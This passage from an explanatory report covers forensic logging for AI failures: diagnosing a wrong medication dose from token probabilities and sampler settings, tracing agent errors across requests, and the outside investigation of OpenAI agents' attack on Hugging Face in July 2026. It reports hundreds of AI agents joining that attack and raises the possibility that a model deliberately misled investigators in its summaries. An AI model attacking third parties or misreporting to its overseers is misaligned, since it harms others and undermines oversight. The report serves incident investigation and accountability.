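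With this record, the engineer first converts the output IDs back into text. If they spell "180.0 mg", the model answered correctly and the fault is in the display. If they spell "1800 mg", the wrong answer differs from the right one by a single extra "0". She or the provider then runs the same IDs through a trusted copy of the model and compares two probabilities for that token, the one the server stored and the one the copy computes:

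| Stored probability of the extra "0" | Copy's probability | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | The prompt: documents, system prompt or template |
| 97% | 0.01% | The server's computation: weights, build, cache or hardware |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | The sampler, or an ordinary unlikely draw |
| 0.01% | 97% | The copy, which probably doesn't match the original server |

If both probabilities are 97%, the copy gave the wrong dose the same probability as the server did, from the same prompt. If the overdose page caused the answer, the prompt IDs will include it, and she can confirm the cause by removing the page and running the prompt again. If only the stored probability is high, the server computed something different from the copy. The identifiers then help her check whether the server ran other weights or whether the bad answers come from one machine.

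If both are low, the settings matter most. Suppose " mg" has nearly all the remaining probability and the server was supposed to apply a top-p of 0.95. " mg" alone passes that threshold, so the sampler should have removed the extra "0" before the draw. Rounding can occasionally push a token across the threshold, but not when the probability is 99.99% and the threshold is 95%, so the extra "0" would be strong evidence of a sampling fault. Karvonen and colleagues treat the difference between such a token and the copy as infinite, then cap it so that one rare case doesn't dominate the score.

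If the server used no top-p limit, the extra "0" could be an ordinary draw with odds of one in 10,000. The engineer can get that figure from the log probability in one pass, but would have needed nearly 30,000 replays for a good chance of seeing the answer at least once. At a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, the odds would be about one in 100 million, and an ordinary draw would be a much less plausible explanation.

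A single answer can still leave some doubt about the sampler. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a simulated bug made the sampler ignore the probabilities for 1% of tokens and choose between the two most likely tokens with equal chance. If the extra "0" were the second most likely token, this bug would produce it about 0.5% of the time, roughly 50 times as often as a working sampler. But if the engineer had put the chance of such a bug at one in 1,000 beforehand, the answer would raise her estimate to only about 5%. Detecting this kind of fault takes evidence from many tokens, so she should check other stored answers from the same replica.

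With the seed, the engineer could use DiFR to check that exact token. According to Karvonen and colleagues, an engineer can still find major sampling bugs from the probabilities alone, but needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect faults such as compressed weights.

### What the record leaves open

The prompt IDs can prove that the overdose page was in the prompt, but not why the search returned it. For that, the company needs a separate record of the search, with the query, the index version and the top documents' scores. The record of the model's prompt and output can prove that the model wrote "180.0", but it can't show what the pharmacist saw. The company would need the version of its display code to find out where the decimal point was lost.

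Some faults in the computation would also be hard to tell apart. If the server's probability was wrong and the copy's was right, the cause could be a defective chip, a damaged cache entry or a routine that fails at one batch size. Storing the batch size at each step would help test for the faulty routine. If the error happened only once, she might need a sample of the internal state from the time of the answer.

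The record's accuracy depends on the provider's honesty and on where in the software the values are read. A server could report a top-p of 0.95 and then fail to apply it, so "effective settings" should mean the values that reached the sampler. A dishonest provider could also record the wrong weights, which is why the identity tests described earlier use evidence from the answers.

The pharmacy company can't create the whole record because only the provider has the final prompt and the identifiers. If the provider returned the IDs, log probabilities, settings and identifiers with each answer, the company could keep them with its search and display records. A provider that wants to hide its system prompt or reasoning could keep the complete record and give the company only a reference to it, but the company would depend on the provider not to delete the record too soon.

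### When harm builds up over many requests

Suppose the company turns the assistant into an agent that reads patient files, calculates doses and prints labels. Early in a session, it reads a weight of 12.0 kg on a scanned form and writes "120 kg" in its notes. Forty requests later, it multiplies 15 by 120 and prints a label for 1,800 mg.

A record of the last request would show a high stored probability for "1800", and a healthy copy would also give it a high probability, because the arithmetic is right for the weight in the prompt. The engineer has to trace the 120 back through the notes to the request that produced it. That request harmed nobody at the time, and a monitor that looked only for dangerous doses would not have flagged it.

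She therefore needs records that link each request to the earlier ones it depends on, and that include every tool call, its result and the time. *AgentReplay* (2026), a tool for measuring how fast servers handle agents, stores much of this. Its traces contain the dependencies between requests, the input token IDs, the output tokens, the length of each tool call and the reason each reply ended. They can also include tool names, arguments and results.

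Replaying an agent can also cause new harm, because its tools affect the world. If the engineer reran the pharmacy agent with its real tools, it might print another label or order more medicine. AgentReplay avoids this by imitating the tool's delay instead of calling the tool. To diagnose the unsafe answer, she would return the tool's stored result to the model, so that each request contained the same information as the original.

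The amount of storage needed depends on how the company saves the prompts. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request. If the first prompt has 500 tokens and each of the next 199 is 500 tokens longer than the one before, the prompts add up to about ten million tokens, or 40 megabytes. Saving only the new tokens from each prompt takes 400 kilobytes, but the company must then also record anything the application removed or rewrote, such as the reasoning that Claude Code mistakenly deleted in 2026.

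Ezell and colleagues match each type of record to the causes it can help investigate. A copy of a web page the agent read is evidence about the agent's surroundings, while a log of changes to the system is evidence about the system's design. Records of the model's reasoning and actions can help investigate both, as well as mistakes in how the agent understood or carried out the task. Even complete logs of one session may not be enough. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

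### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case that is much harder to trace, because hundreds of agents took part and exchanged messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what outsiders could learn from the records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

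OpenAI originally planned for them to spend two days at its offices. They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. By the end of that visit they had about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but most of the entries had arrived too late to analyze properly. They returned for two days in early August and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back for two more days and gave them a more complete set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' unedited reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

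To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93. For six more, they found the agent that had probably written the message but not the action, and the last one remained unexplained. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An engineer could use the same test on any collection of logs by taking events from one source and looking for them in another.

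The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check, so at least some of this information existed outside the transcripts.

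Some of the records were also unreliable, so the investigators couldn't treat every entry as an accurate account of what had happened.

The volume of data was another problem. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. For example, one agent left out a lot of data when preparing a chart. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that its summaries were deliberately misleading, although they found no case of this. Complete records would not have solved the volume problem, because people could read only a small part of them.

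Before the visits, METR had set out what outside investigators would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*:

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the board activity |
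| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data | None, because causes in training were outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with writing and revision in between |

Wijk and colleagues could describe the order of events and the explanations agents gave in their reasoning. They couldn't establish why a large share of the runs stopped at the same time early on 12 July, or rule out that other models had produced a small part of the activity. The agreed questions also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

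About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't run the kind of test the pharmacy engineer could, removing a document and asking again. They could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change its instructions and see whether it would still have joined.
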